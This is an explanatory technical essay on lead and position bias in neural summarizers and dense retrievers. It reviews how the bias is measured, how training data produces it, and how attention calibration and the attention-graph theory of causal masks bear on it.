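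*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that language models' summaries lean slightly towards the start of the source. Their average similarity scores were 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning and 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle. On a collection of news interviews, between 4.0% and 6.1% of summaries clearly favoured the beginning. The comparison includes no human summaries, so the lean could reflect where the important material was.

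Together, Kim's result and Rahimi and colleagues' finding suggest that the strong preference for the opening came from training on news summaries. This isn't conclusive, because the prompted models also differ from KoBART and See's summarizer in architecture, size and general training, and none of these studies varied one factor at a time.

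## Measuring the bias against human summaries: BART, Pegasus and Flan-T5

BART, Pegasus and Flan-T5 write their own sentences instead of copying them from the article as BanditSum does, so researchers have to infer which part of the article each sentence draws on. Chhabra and colleagues devised a way to do this for whole datasets and compare the results with human summaries. They applied it to these three encoder-decoder models and to three decoder-only models, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2 and Dolly-v2.

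### From summary sentences to a distance

Chhabra and colleagues first match each summary sentence to the article sentence with the most similar TF-IDF weights, which are higher for words that are rare in the collection. In the kayak story, the model's summary shares "kayaking", "trip", "serene" and "river" with the article's opening sentence, while the human summary shares "despair", "triumph" and "adventure" with the closing one.

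Because articles differ in length, sentence 12 may fall near the end of one and in the middle of another. Chhabra and colleagues therefore divide every article into $K=10$ segments of nearly equal length. For an article with $N$ sentences, numbered from 0, let $c$ be $N/K$ rounded down and $d$ the remainder. Segment $j$ then contains the sentences from

$$(j-1)\,c+\min(j-1,d)\quad\text{to}\quad j\,c+\min(j,d)-1$$

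This adds one of the $d$ leftover sentences to each of the first $d$ segments. An article of 33 sentences, about the CNN/Daily Mail average, has $c=3$ and $d=3$, so its first three segments have four sentences each and the other seven have three each.

Counting the matches in each segment over a whole dataset gives two distributions, one for the human summaries and one for the model's. The Wasserstein distance between them is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the share of sentences moved times the number of segments they move. For segments in a row, it equals

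$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|H_k-M_k\right|$$

where $H_k$ is the share of human summary sentences that match the first $k$ segments and $M_k$ is the same share for the model.

A simpler example uses three segments instead of ten. The human summaries draw 1/3 of their sentences from each segment, while the model's shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. After the first segment, the running totals are 0.33 and 0.70, a difference of 0.37. After the second, they are 0.67 and 0.90, a difference of 0.23. The distance is the sum of these differences, 0.37 + 0.23 = 0.6 segments, which means that the model's sentences come from 0.6 segments earlier than the human ones on average.

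A model with shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 would also get 0.6, because the distance has no direction. Telling lead bias from a preference for the end requires looking at the distributions themselves. Sun and colleagues' measure for summaries of conversations gives both the direction and the size of a bias.

Pooling the whole dataset also hides mistakes that cancel out. If the human summaries use the opening of article A and the ending of article B, and the model does the reverse, the two distributions are identical and the distance is zero. A large distance is evidence of position bias, but a small one doesn't show that the model chose the right content from any given article.

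### Four datasets

Chhabra and colleagues used the test sets of CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, posts from the forum Reddit, and News Summary, a collection built for detecting fake news. The human summaries in CNN/Daily Mail and News Summary drew mostly on the openings of the articles, while those in Reddit and XSum drew roughly evenly on all ten segments.

| Dataset | Test articles | Sentences per summary | Where human summaries draw from | Distance for Flan-T5 |
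|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 11,490 | 3.8 | mostly the opening | about 0.050 |
| News Summary | 1,000 | 1.0 | mostly the opening | 0.024 |
| Reddit | 4,214 | 1.4 | evenly | about 0.050 |
| XSum | 11,334 | 1.0 | evenly | 0.015 |

BART was heavily biased on all four datasets and had low ROUGE scores. Pegasus also did poorly. On XSum, both relied strongly on the opening, although the human summaries did not. The decoder-only models also relied on the opening in XSum, but they had little bias on the other three datasets, except for Dolly-v2 on Reddit.

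Flan-T5 stayed close to the human distribution throughout. Its distance on Reddit was about the same as Llama-2's 0.044. Chhabra and colleagues do not state the unit of their distances. If the unit is one segment, Flan-T5's distance of 0.015 on XSum corresponds to moving 1.5% of the summary sentences by one segment. If it is the length of the article, the share rises to 15%, which is still a small shift. They plot the distances for BART and Pegasus but do not give the numbers.

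Chhabra and colleagues suggest that XSum is difficult because it requires the most compression, with articles of up to 286 sentences summarized in one. A model that must pick one sentence may well pick an early one. But heavy compression alone can't explain the other models' bias, because the average XSum article has only 19 sentences and Flan-T5 came closest to the human distribution on this dataset.

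ROUGE scores are a poor substitute for measuring the distance from the human pattern. Across the five models other than Flan-T5, models with higher ROUGE scores tended to be further from the human pattern on XSum but closer to it on Reddit and News Summary. Five models is a small sample for a correlation, but the opposite results are enough to show that neither measure predicts the other in general.

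### Does BART just copy the article?

The versions of BART and Pegasus in this comparison had only general pre-training, with no fine-tuning on articles paired with human summaries. This matters for BART because it was pre-trained to restore corrupted text, such as documents with some stretches replaced by a mask symbol (*BART*, 2019). An intact article needs no repair, so BART's natural output is a copy of the article from the first word up to the length limit. That would look like extreme lead bias, although the copying involves no selection of important content.

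Zhu and colleagues' count of new phrases on XSum fits this. Untuned BART reused the article's leading sentence most, and fine-tuning on human summaries reduced this reuse nearly to the level in those summaries.

Other results suggest that the untuned BART does not cleanly copy the opening of its input. On CNN/Daily Mail, it scored 7.5 ROUGE-1 points below lead-3, whereas a copy of the article's opening should score near lead-3. A copy would also read well, but judges rated the readability of the untuned BART's DUC 2003 summaries at 3.72 out of 5, against 4.92 for the lead baseline.

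One of the untuned BART's summaries helps to explain the low ratings. The article is about a pupil whose school objected to her bright ginger hair. The summary starts with her school, which the article names in its second sentence, then falls into a loop of phrases such as "how it is how the hair of a girl's hair", and ends with a shortened version of the article's first sentence. So the model reuses the opening, but it also breaks down in ways that simple copying would not produce. The position of the closest article sentence means little for a summary like this one, because the matching depends on a few repeated words.

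Pegasus had a pre-training task closer to summarization. Its designers removed important sentences from each document and trained the model to write them. *PRIMERA* (2021), a study of multi-document summarization, compared the models without fine-tuning. Pegasus scored higher than BART on ROUGE-1, by 32.0 to 27.3 on a collection of news clusters but only 29.5 to 29.2 on scientific papers. Neither model had learned how long a summary should be, so *PRIMERA* set the length limit to the average length of the human summaries. An untuned model's output length is therefore partly the experimenter's choice, and if the model copies from the start of the input, a longer limit also moves the average source position later.

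Even Pegasus may copy from its input when untuned. In the Hugging Face forum post *PEGASUS extracting from input instead of abstrative summarization*, a user reports that the same untuned version returned only extracts from the input. This is one person's experience, and the user doesn't say which parts the model extracted.

### Same architecture, different training

BART, Pegasus and Flan-T5 all have a two-way encoder and a decoder with cross-attention. If that design produced lead bias by itself, Flan-T5 should have shown it too. Unlike the other two, Flan-T5 was further trained on instructions, which probably included news summarization, though Chhabra and colleagues don't say so. Its position encoding and pre-training also differ from theirs, so the comparison can't show which difference explains its low distance from the human summaries.

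In the same paper, Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned BART and Pegasus on each of the four datasets and tested each resulting model on all four. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, the models followed the human distribution closely. When the datasets differed, the bias was high. Each model's architecture and pre-training stayed the same, so the difference must come from the summaries used in fine-tuning, or from how well they suited the test articles.

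The odds calculation for news would predict this for a model trained on CNN/Daily Mail and tested on Reddit posts, where human summaries use the whole text. A model trained on Reddit makes the opposite error on news. It uses the opening too little, which would also count as position bias under the definition used here.

A mismatch between training and test datasets also lowers accuracy. In *Improving Zero and Few-Shot Abstractive Summarization with Intermediate Fine-tuning and Data Augmentation*, Fabbri, Han and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BART on one dataset and tested it on another. The best of these models on CNN/Daily Mail was trained on Reddit and scored 36.81 on ROUGE-1, still below lead-3. They then trained WikiTransfer, their version of BART that learns from the openings of Wikipedia articles, using only pairs that resembled the target dataset in length and in how much the summary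 copied from the article. WikiTransfer scored 39.11 on CNN/Daily Mail and 31.85 on XSum, where the best model trained on another dataset scored 24.04.

These gains come from matching length and style as well as position, and Fabbri and colleagues did not trace which parts of the articles the summaries used. Their results show that the way a model summarizes depends on its training pairs, but not how much of the loss comes from drawing on the wrong parts of the articles.

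Fine-tuning doesn't always erase what a model learned earlier. In translation, *On the Copying Behaviors of Pre-Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports that models initialized with pre-trained weights copied 10.8% of their tokens from the source sentence, compared with 9.3% for models trained from scratch. Among decoder-only models, *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023) found a stronger position bias in the base versions of Llama-2 than in the chat-tuned versions, and concludes that the models acquire the bias in pre-training. That fits the contrast between untuned BART and its fine-tuned versions, though Llama-2 and BART have different pre-training tasks.

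### The dispute over word matching

All of these distances depend on finding the right source sentence. A method that looks for shared words fails when a summary rephrases the article, and Rahimi and colleagues argue that this failure has produced much of the reported position bias.

One of their examples is an XSum summary about Liberal Democrats losing three strongholds in the Scottish Highlands. A human annotator would match it to the article's sentence about the "defeat of Lib Dems". Matching by bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words) instead chose a later sentence in which a politician says the Liberal Democrats should hold their heads high. That sentence shares the party's name with the summary but doesn't mention lost seats.

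Rahimi and colleagues compare sentences by meaning with a cross-encoder, which reads a summary sentence and an article sentence together and rates their similarity. For each summary sentence, they rank the article sentences by this rating, find the largest drop between consecutive ratings, and keep as its sources the sentences above the drop that also rate well above average. A summary sentence can therefore have several sources.

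They checked the method against human judgments that Suhara and Alikaniotis (2024), in *Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization*, had collected for the summaries of fine-tuned Pegasus models and for the human summaries of the same articles. Expert annotators marked every article sentence that contributed to a summary. Precision is the share of sentences chosen by a method that the annotators had also marked:

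| Matching method | Precision on XSum | Precision on CNN/Daily Mail | Position error on XSum | Position error on CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bigrams | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Cross-encoder | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The position error is the Wasserstein distance between the positions a method finds and those the annotators marked. Bigram matching found too few sources at the beginning of the articles and too many at the end.

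Rahimi and colleagues used the cross-encoder to examine five decoder-only models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral, Phi-3, Qwen and a small Llama-3.2. On XSum, the average source position, on the same scale from 0 to 1, was 0.31 for the human summaries and between 0.35 and 0.40 for the models. An even spread would average about 0.5, so by this measure the models' summaries draw disproportionately on the opening, but less than the human summaries do.

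Chhabra and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion on the same dataset. Both studies tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, but with different versions of the model and different samples of articles. The human summaries came from the same collection, so the studies' disagreement about those summaries must be mostly due to how each matched summaries to articles.

Word matching may be unreliable on XSum because its human summaries are the introductory sentences of the BBC articles, which are removed from the text that the model receives. Annotators in a study by Suhara and Alikaniotis said they could not write 51.7% of the human XSum summaries from the sentences they had marked, compared with 8.2% of the CNN/Daily Mail ones. A fact that appears nowhere in the remaining article has no source sentence, but the method of Chhabra and colleagues assigns it one anyway. These arbitrary matches would make the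 human distribution look more even across the article than it is.

Chhabra and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the matching method. Replacing TF-IDF with ROUGE-1 changed Llama-2's distance on Reddit only from 0.044 to 0.046, and matching each XSum summary sentence to its two or three closest article sentences left the pattern much the same. But TF-IDF and ROUGE-1 both count shared words, so they are likely to produce the same errors. Rahimi and colleagues tested bigram matching but not TF-IDF, which can match on a single rare word and may be more accurate.

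Some bias remained even with the cross-encoder. On scientific papers, 38% of the content in Mistral's summaries came from the first section of the document, compared with 27% for the human summaries.

### What holds for the encoder-decoders

Rahimi and colleagues tested no encoder-decoder models, so their findings are relevant to BART, Pegasus and Flan-T5 only for what they show about the reliability of word matching. That reliability depends on how much a summary copies from its source. In the sample annotated for Suhara and Alikaniotis, only 19.3% of the bigrams in the fine-tuned Pegasus's CNN/Daily Mail summaries were new. For those summaries, word-overlap methods ranked the true source sentences near the top and outperformed the more complicated method that worked best on XSum. In the XSum sample, 73.5% of the bigrams in Pegasus's summaries and 82.5% of those in the human summaries were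 new.

Matching errors can create an apparent bias as well as hide a real one. In the three-segment example, suppose that human and model summaries both draw on the segments in shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the true distance is zero. If the model copies, all its matches are correct. If half of the human matches are random, the measured human shares become 0.52, 0.27 and 0.22, and the measured distance is 0.3. Now suppose that the human shares are even and the model shares stay the same, so the true distance is 0.6. If half of the matches are random for both human and model summaries, the measured distance falls to 0.3.

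The XSum result for BART and Pegasus looks like the first of these cases. Summaries from untuned models that copy would be easy to match to the source, while the rephrased human summaries would look more evenly spread than they are. Some of the reported lead bias on XSum is probably an artefact, but how much can't be estimated from the charts. Flan-T5's distance of 0.015 may be too low if Flan-T5 rephrases as freely as the human summaries do, because both would then look more evenly spread than they are.

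The evidence for BART's bias is stronger on CNN/Daily Mail because word matching works better there, although some of BART's output was hardly a summary. Neither study compares the Reddit matches with human annotations, so the distances for Reddit have not been directly checked.

Matching errors are a less convincing explanation for the effect of mismatched fine-tuning, because each test set has one human distribution, and its errors are the same whichever dataset BART or Pegasus was trained on. Fine-tuning changes how freely a model rephrases, though, so matching errors could account for part of the difference between matched and mismatched models. They would have to be large to account for all of it, especially in tests on CNN/Daily Mail.

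Suhara and Alikaniotis also tried methods that use the summarizer itself instead of comparing texts. The best one on XSum removes one article sentence at a time and measures how much the model's probability for the same summary falls. A large drop means that the model relied on the sentence. The method scored 0.78 at ranking the source sentences of Pegasus's XSum summaries, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.67 for ROUGE.

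The cross-attention weights, averaged over all layers and heads, scored 0.48, lower than the 0.53 of LexRank, which ranks article sentences by how central they are without using the summary. A plot of averaged cross-attention that peaks at the start of an article is therefore weak evidence that the summary's content came from there.

A summarizer also uses sentences that supply none of the summary's content. Suhara and Alikaniotis gave the fine-tuned Pegasus only the source sentences that the same annotators had marked in each article, and its ROUGE-1 score on XSum fell from 53.40 to 48.36. With the full text of one article, it correctly wrote that the Conservatives had taken control of Derbyshire County Council, but with only the source sentences, it attributed the news to a Conservative leader whose name is not in the article.

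## A T5 retriever followed through its training

In *Dwell in the Beginning*, Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024) trained a T5 model to search web documents and tested it after each stage of training. This can show when the model began to favor the opening of its input, which tests on finished summarizers can't. The model produces vectors instead of summaries, but its decoder uses the input through cross-attention, as a summarizer's does.

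### From a document to a single vector

A dense retriever is a search system that represents each document as a single vector, called an embedding, which it computes ahead of time. When a query arrives, the system embeds it too and ranks the documents by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. This makes searching fast, but the model has to compress each document before the query is known.

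In Coelho and colleagues' retriever, the T5 decoder takes a single step after the encoder has read the document. A summarizer would use the decoder's output vector to predict the first word of its summary, but the retriever keeps this 768-dimensional vector as the embedding. The decoder takes no later steps in which it could attend to other parts of the input, so text that gets little weight in this step hardly affects the embedding, unless the encoder has already mixed its content into the vectors of other tokens.

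Coelho and colleagues started from T5-base, which has about 220 million parameters, and extended its input to 2,048 tokens. They replaced T5's learned relative position embeddings with a rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The match between two tokens therefore depends on how far apart they are.

### Three stages of training

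The model was first trained on T5's original task, filling in masked spans, using 8 billion tokens of text from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of search queries and web pages. Training masked 15% of each input in spans of about three tokens, and the model had to generate the missing text.

Next came contrastive pre-training, which teaches a model to give related texts similar embeddings. It used no queries. The procedure cut two random crops from each document, each covering 10% to 50% of the input, and treated them as a matching pair. Crops from other documents served as non-matches. For a crop $s$ with its partner $s^+$ and non-matches $s_j^-$, the loss is

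$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(f(s),f(s^+))}}{e^{\cos(f(s),f(s^+))}+\sum_j e^{\cos(f(s),f(s_j^-))}}$$

where $f$ is the embedding. Suppose a crop has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and 0.1 to each of three non-matches. The fraction is then 2.23 / (2.23 + 3.32), or 0.40, and the loss is 0.91. Training lowers the loss by moving the partners closer together and the non-matches further away.

Fine-tuning on MS MARCO used the same loss, but paired real queries with documents that answer them instead of pairing two crops. Each query also came with nine hard negatives, which are documents that a retriever ranks highly but that are not marked as relevant.

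The finished model scored 0.414 on MS MARCO in mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right document. Comparable models scored 0.384 to 0.405, and RepLLaMA, a decoder-only model about 30 times as large, scored 0.456. Contrastive pre-training helped, raising the score after one round of fine-tuning from 0.350 to 0.372.

### What the tests found at each stage

Coelho and colleagues tested the model after the span-filling stage by dividing the input into ten equal windows and hiding 7,000 random three-token spans in each. The model was about equally accurate in all ten. The original T5-base did slightly better at later positions, the opposite of lead bias.

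They also cut each of 24,000 documents into ten equal pieces, embedded each piece separately and compared its embedding with that of the whole document. After span filling, the similarity was about the same for all ten pieces. After contrastive pre-training, it was highest for the first piece and tended to fall for later ones. Averaging the encoder's token vectors, without using the decoder, gave the same decline.

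That last result suggests that the decoder's single step is not the only source of the problem. An average gives every token's vector the same weight, so if the decline reflects position, the bias must already be in the encoder's vectors. A two-way encoder could produce it by copying content from the opening into later tokens' vectors, or by making the early vectors longer, so that they count for more in the average.

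For the fine-tuned model, Coelho and colleagues moved the answer itself. They took 1,130 queries whose relevant passage they could locate exactly in a longer document. With a document of $l_d$ tokens and a passage of $l_p$ tokens, they inserted the passage at ten evenly spaced points:

$$I_i=(i-1)\,\frac{l_d-l_p}{9},\qquad i=1,\dots,10$$

A 100-token passage in a 1,000-token document would be moved to start at token 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900. The retriever searched the collection once with the documents unchanged and once for each of the ten positions. Retrieval scores were higher than in the unchanged run when the passage came first and lower when it was anywhere else. Further fine-tuning widened the gap. Scores did not recover at the end of the document, so the pattern is lead bias rather than the "lost in the middle" effect.

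Disruption to the surrounding text can't explain the result. Moving the passage to the end disrupts the document no more than moving it to the beginning, but only moving it to the beginning helped.

The evidence for the contrastive stage is weaker, because the ten-piece test never moves any text. If the first tenth of a web page sums up the rest, its embedding should be closest to that of the whole page even in an unbiased model. The flat result after span filling is also ambiguous, because nothing had yet trained the decoder's vector to represent a document, and a vector that carries little content could be equally similar to every piece. The tests show that something changed during contrastive pre-training, but not how much of it was position bias.

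A controlled test of other retrievers supports Coelho and colleagues' reading. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compares retrieval scores when the sentence containing the answer comes first or last in a document. For a question about Wonyong Sung's citizenship, for example, the sentence identifying him as a South Korean professor appears at the start or end of a page about people named Won-yong. The test uses 250 such cases, with every other mention of the person or the answer removed. Moving the evidence sentence away from the start lowered the scores of all the models compared, including Contriever, an encoder-only model pre-trained on random crops by the method that Coelho and colleagues adopted. The effect was among the strongest in a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, which fits the stage-by-stage account.

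### Why even crops could produce an uneven model

Coelho and colleagues drew their crops at random from the whole input, so the sampling did not favor the opening and, if anything, favored the middle. A crop that covers 30% of a document and can start anywhere it fits includes the document's midpoint 43% of the time (0.3/0.7). It includes a point 5% from the start only 7% of the time (0.05/0.7), and the same is true of a point 5% from the end. The overlap between two crops is also as likely to lie at the end of a crop as at its start.

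Coelho and colleagues therefore attribute the bias to how people write web pages, often in the inverted pyramid style. They don't explain how this would work with random crops, but a plausible explanation is that if a page moves from general points to details, so does almost any stretch of it. The first sentences of a crop would then be closer to the page's overall topic than the last ones, and so more useful for recognizing another crop from the same page. A model trained on millions of such pairs could learn to rely on the start of any text it receives.

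They inferred this but did not test it by repeating the contrastive stage on shuffled documents or on texts without this structure. Document length could also help explain the result. Because a crop covers at most half of the input, the model never embedded more than 1,024 tokens at a time during this stage, but the tests used whole documents, which could be twice as long. The later positions may have counted for less partly because this stage did not train the model to embed them. Repeating the test on documents shorter than 1,024 tokens would help separate the two explanations.

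The closest experiment to the missing one used models that match captions to images. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* compares a text encoder trained on ordinary long captions with one trained on captions with shuffled sentences. Moving the first segment of a caption to the end lowered retrieval accuracy from 0.581 to 0.278 in the ordinary model and from 0.581 to 0.382 in the shuffled one. Shuffling reduced the drop by about a third, so writing order seems to be only part of the cause. But both models started from CLIP, which had already been trained on unshuffled captions, so some of the remaining bias may come from that earlier training.

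RepLLaMA showed the same pattern as the T5 retriever when Coelho and colleagues moved the relevant passage. This version of LLaMA-2 was fine-tuned for retrieval directly on MS MARCO, without training on crops, so contrastive pre-training on crops is not necessary for lead bias. The T5 retriever was also fine-tuned on MS MARCO, and that shared data may cause the bias in both models. But RepLLaMA is decoder-only, so its causal mask could also contribute.

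### Where MS MARCO's answers are

Relevant passages in MS MARCO tend to appear early in a document, so training on it rewards a retriever for favoring the opening. Coelho and colleagues located the relevant passage in 75,000 of the training documents and found a median starting point of 746 characters, about 125 words. In a document that fills the T5 retriever's 2,048 tokens, that is within the first tenth. This median somewhat overstates the skew, because it measures absolute position and short documents can't have late answers.

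Three years earlier, Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues (2021) had found a similar problem in MS MARCO's shorter texts. Their paper, *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking*, studied re-rankers, models that reorder a short list of results from a faster search method. The answers in MS MARCO passages cluster near the beginning, while those in SQuAD are spread more evenly. They suggest that the annotation procedure may be responsible. MS MARCO's annotators judged ten passages per question and may have preferred those with an early answer, whereas SQuAD's annotators wrote questions about a given passage. In an earlier study, annotators who saw one passage at a time chose answers evenly across it.

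To remove the skew, Hofstätter and colleagues cut each passage at a random word and swapped the two parts. The passage keeps all its words and has only one break, but the answer can now be anywhere. They trained and tested the models on both the original and the swapped passages. The scores here are nDCG@10. With one right answer per query, the score is 100 if that answer always ranks first, 63 if it always ranks second, and 0 if it is never in the top ten.

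| Model and training data | Original test passages | Swapped test passages |
|---|---|---|
| Re-ranker that reads query and passage together, original | 43.2 | 39.5 |
| Same model, swapped | 41.6 | 41.5 |
| One vector each for query and passage, original | 37.3 | 32.9 |
| Same model, swapped | 36.2 | 36.4 |

Both models are built on an encoder-only network. When trained on the original passages, they lost about four points once the answers could be anywhere. Training on swapped passages removed that loss but lowered scores by one or two points on the original test, where expecting an early answer helps. On SQuAD, where the answers were already spread out, swapping made almost no difference.

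### Choosing the bias by choosing the data

The MS MARCO results are consistent with a bias that comes from the data, but these studies did not control where answers appeared in long training documents. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* controls this position. A language model wrote its training questions, each about the beginning, middle or end of a Wikipedia article, and three re-rankers had to agree that the intended third was the best match. Eight models, four encoder-only and four decoder-only, were each fine-tuned four times on about 41,000 examples, once with questions about each third alone and once with an even mixture.

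All eight models came to favor the part of the document that their training questions were about. ModernBERT-large, a two-way encoder, scored 77.8 on questions about the beginning of a document after training on beginnings, and 47.5 after training on endings. On questions about the end, it scored 44.7 after training on beginnings and 74.3 after training on endings. The decoder-only models' preference also depended on their training questions, although before fine-tuning they favored the end of the text, while the encoders slightly favored the beginning.

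Training on the even mixture reduced the bias. The paper measures bias with a position sensitivity index, which is 1 minus the ratio of the worst score at any position to the best. A model that scores 80 at its best position and 60 at its worst has an index of 0.25. On a test with short passages, the even mixture lowered the index by 57% to 87% compared with the worst of the three deliberately skewed versions of each model. The reduction could be smaller for a retriever with an ordinary training history.

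Standard benchmarks can hide this improvement. On FEVER, a fact-checking collection whose evidence is mostly near the start of the document, the eight models averaged 49.1 after training on beginnings and 35.7 after balanced training. On SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out, balanced training scored higher, with an average of 39.3 against 35.1. A retriever can therefore score higher on a benchmark by favoring the opening, much as lead-3 does on CNN/Daily Mail.

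These experiments show that fine-tuning data can set the direction of the bias, whatever the architecture. They don't explain why the T5 retriever's embeddings already favored the opening of the text after training on random crops, before any training on questions.

Document length also affects position bias. *PosIR*, a benchmark by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), groups test documents by length before comparing answer positions, so that a model's general weakness on long texts isn't mistaken for position bias. Across ten embedding models, the average sensitivity index was 0.18 for documents of up to 512 tokens and 0.41 for those between 1,536 and 2,048. The index uses only the best and worst of 20 positions, so chance keeps it above zero, but chance is unlikely to explain such a steep rise. Most of the models favored the beginning. NV-Embed-v2, which learned mainly from short inputs,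 favored the end, and its overall score fell from 70.5 on the shortest documents to 16.3 on the longest. Zeng and colleagues found no clear link between a model's sensitivity and whether its attention was one-way or two-way.

### Correcting the embeddings

Retraining on balanced data is not always practical, so some researchers change the attention weights of a trained model instead. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* measures position bias in mGTE, an encoder-only model that uses the final vector of a special start token as the embedding. Its test documents join several unrelated Wikipedia articles in every possible order, which separates the effect of position from that of content. With three German articles, the embedding's similarity to the first article was 0.94 and to each of the others 0.43. With English articles, the scores were more even, at 0.75, 0.70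 and 0.64.

In mGTE, the start token gives the most attention to the first stretch of text. The correction divides the document into baskets of, for example, 128 tokens and gives every basket the same total attention, while keeping the proportions within each basket. Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval*, found that this full correction could lower search quality, and designed a gentler version. It leaves the start token's attention to itself, $a_s$, unchanged and moves the rest towards equal shares for the $n$ baskets. The new weight of token $k$ is

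$$w_k=(1-\lambda)\,a_k+\lambda\,\frac{1-a_s}{n}\cdot\frac{a_k}{A_k}$$

where $a_k$ is the token's original weight, $A_k$ is the original total for its basket, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction from 0 to 1. Suppose the start token gives 0.4 to itself and 0.4, 0.15 and 0.05 to three baskets. Equal shares would be 0.2 each. With $\lambda=0.5$, the baskets receive 0.30, 0.175 and 0.125, so the opening keeps an advantage, but a smaller one.

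Michail and colleagues tested the method on web texts of 500 to 1,024 words, with questions about the beginning, middle or end. They applied it to the second half of the model's layers and only to documents, not to queries. They compared it with splitting each document into chunks and averaging the chunks' embeddings. The scores are nDCG@10:

| Model and treatment | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
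| mGTE, unchanged | 87.2 | 78.0 | 72.2 |
| mGTE, half strength | 85.9 | 80.2 | 75.3 |
| mGTE, full strength | 82.9 | 81.9 | 76.9 |
| mGTE, average of chunks | 76.9 | 78.8 | 74.7 |
| BGE-M3, unchanged | 88.8 | 78.4 | 71.9 |
| BGE-M3, half strength | 86.6 | 80.6 | 75.5 |
| BGE-M3, full strength | 77.3 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| BGE-M3, average of chunks | 73.7 | 77.6 | 72.8 |

At half strength, both models gained about three points or more at the end and lost one or two at the beginning. At full strength, BGE-M3, another encoder-only model, scored almost evenly across positions, but mostly because it lost more than eleven points at the beginning.

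The half-strength setting also worked on *PosIR*, which was not used to choose it. For the longest documents, the sensitivity index fell from 0.62 to 0.50 for mGTE and from 0.36 to 0.22 for BGE-M3, and the overall scores rose by 2.3 and 0.6 points. Averaging chunks lowered the scores by 4.5 and 10.4 points. On a general benchmark of mostly short texts, the half-strength correction lowered the scores by a negligible 0.15 and 0.27 points.

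The correction's success shows that the start token's attention carries much of the bias into the embedding. But the attention mechanism may not be the original cause, because the model learned those weights in training. None of these studies tried the correction on Coelho and colleagues' T5 retriever, where it would mean evening out the cross-attention in the decoder's single step. That might not be enough, since the same decline appeared when the encoder's vectors were averaged.

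Another option is to avoid compressing the document into one vector. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) compares retrieval methods on SQuAD questions grouped by where the answer starts. With one vector per passage, BGE-M3 scored 84.5 when the answer started in the first 100 characters and 74.6 when it started after character 500. With one vector per token, the same model's score fell only from 89.9 to 86.4. A re-ranker that reads the query and passage together went from 93.5 to 94.5. Reading them together does not always prevent a drop, however. Hofstätter and colleagues' re-ranker also did so, but it lost nearly four points on the swapped passages after training on the original MS MARCO.

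## What attention theory predicts for one-way and two-way reading

The retrieval experiments showed that training data can push a model's preference toward the beginning, middle or end of a text, but not whether attention would favor the beginning without that push. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that attention does favor the beginning in a simplified Transformer with a causal mask, and that this preference grows with the network's depth. An encoder-decoder model reads its input without a causal mask, so the same analysis predicts something different.

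### How the first token gains influence

Wu and colleagues treat the attention mask as a directed graph. Each token is a point, and an arrow runs from token $j$ to token $i$ if $i$ can attend to $j$. With a causal mask, arrows run only from earlier tokens to later ones and from each token to itself. Without a mask, they run between all pairs in both directions.

Each layer moves information one step along the arrows. In the first layer, "witch" can take in content directly from "The". In the second, it can also get that content through "green", whose vector now contains some of "The". The strength of one route is the product of the attention weights along it, and the total influence of one token on another is the sum over all routes. Matrix multiplication does this sum:

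$$P^{(t)}=A^{(t)}A^{(t-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}$$

Row $i$ of the table $A^{(t)}$ holds the attention weights that token $i$ gives to every token in layer $t$. The entry $P^{(t)}_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s context that comes from input token $j$ after $t$ layers. Each row adds up to 1.

The theorem for the causal mask has two parts. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share in every token's context approaches 1, and the share of any later token shrinks at least exponentially:

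$$\lim_{t\to\infty}P^{(t)}_{i1}=1,\qquad P^{(t)}_{ij}\le C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\bigr)^{t-1}\quad\text{for } 1<j\le i$$

$C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is the minimum weight that every token gives to each token it can see. The $j-1$ tokens before token $j$ cannot attend to it, so their vectors never contain any of its content. Every token from $j$ onward still gives each of these earlier tokens at least $\varepsilon$ of its attention, so at least $(j-1)\,\varepsilon$ goes to vectors that contain nothing from token $j$. Token $j$ loses that fraction of its influence at every layer. The first token loses no influence because no tokens come before it.

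Suppose that "The green witch" passes through layers in which each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. "The" attends only to itself, "green" gives half its attention to "The" and half to itself, and "witch" gives a third to each of the three. After one layer, "The" makes up 0.33 of the context of "witch". In the second layer, "witch" averages three vectors in which the share of "The" is 1, 0.5 and 0.33, so the share in "witch" rises to 0.61. After the third layer it is 0.79.

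| Layers | "The" in "witch", one-way | "green" in "witch", one-way | "witch" in "witch", one-way | "The" in "witch", two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

This calculation does not depend on what the words mean. "The" ends up with nearly all the influence, even though it is the least informative of the three.

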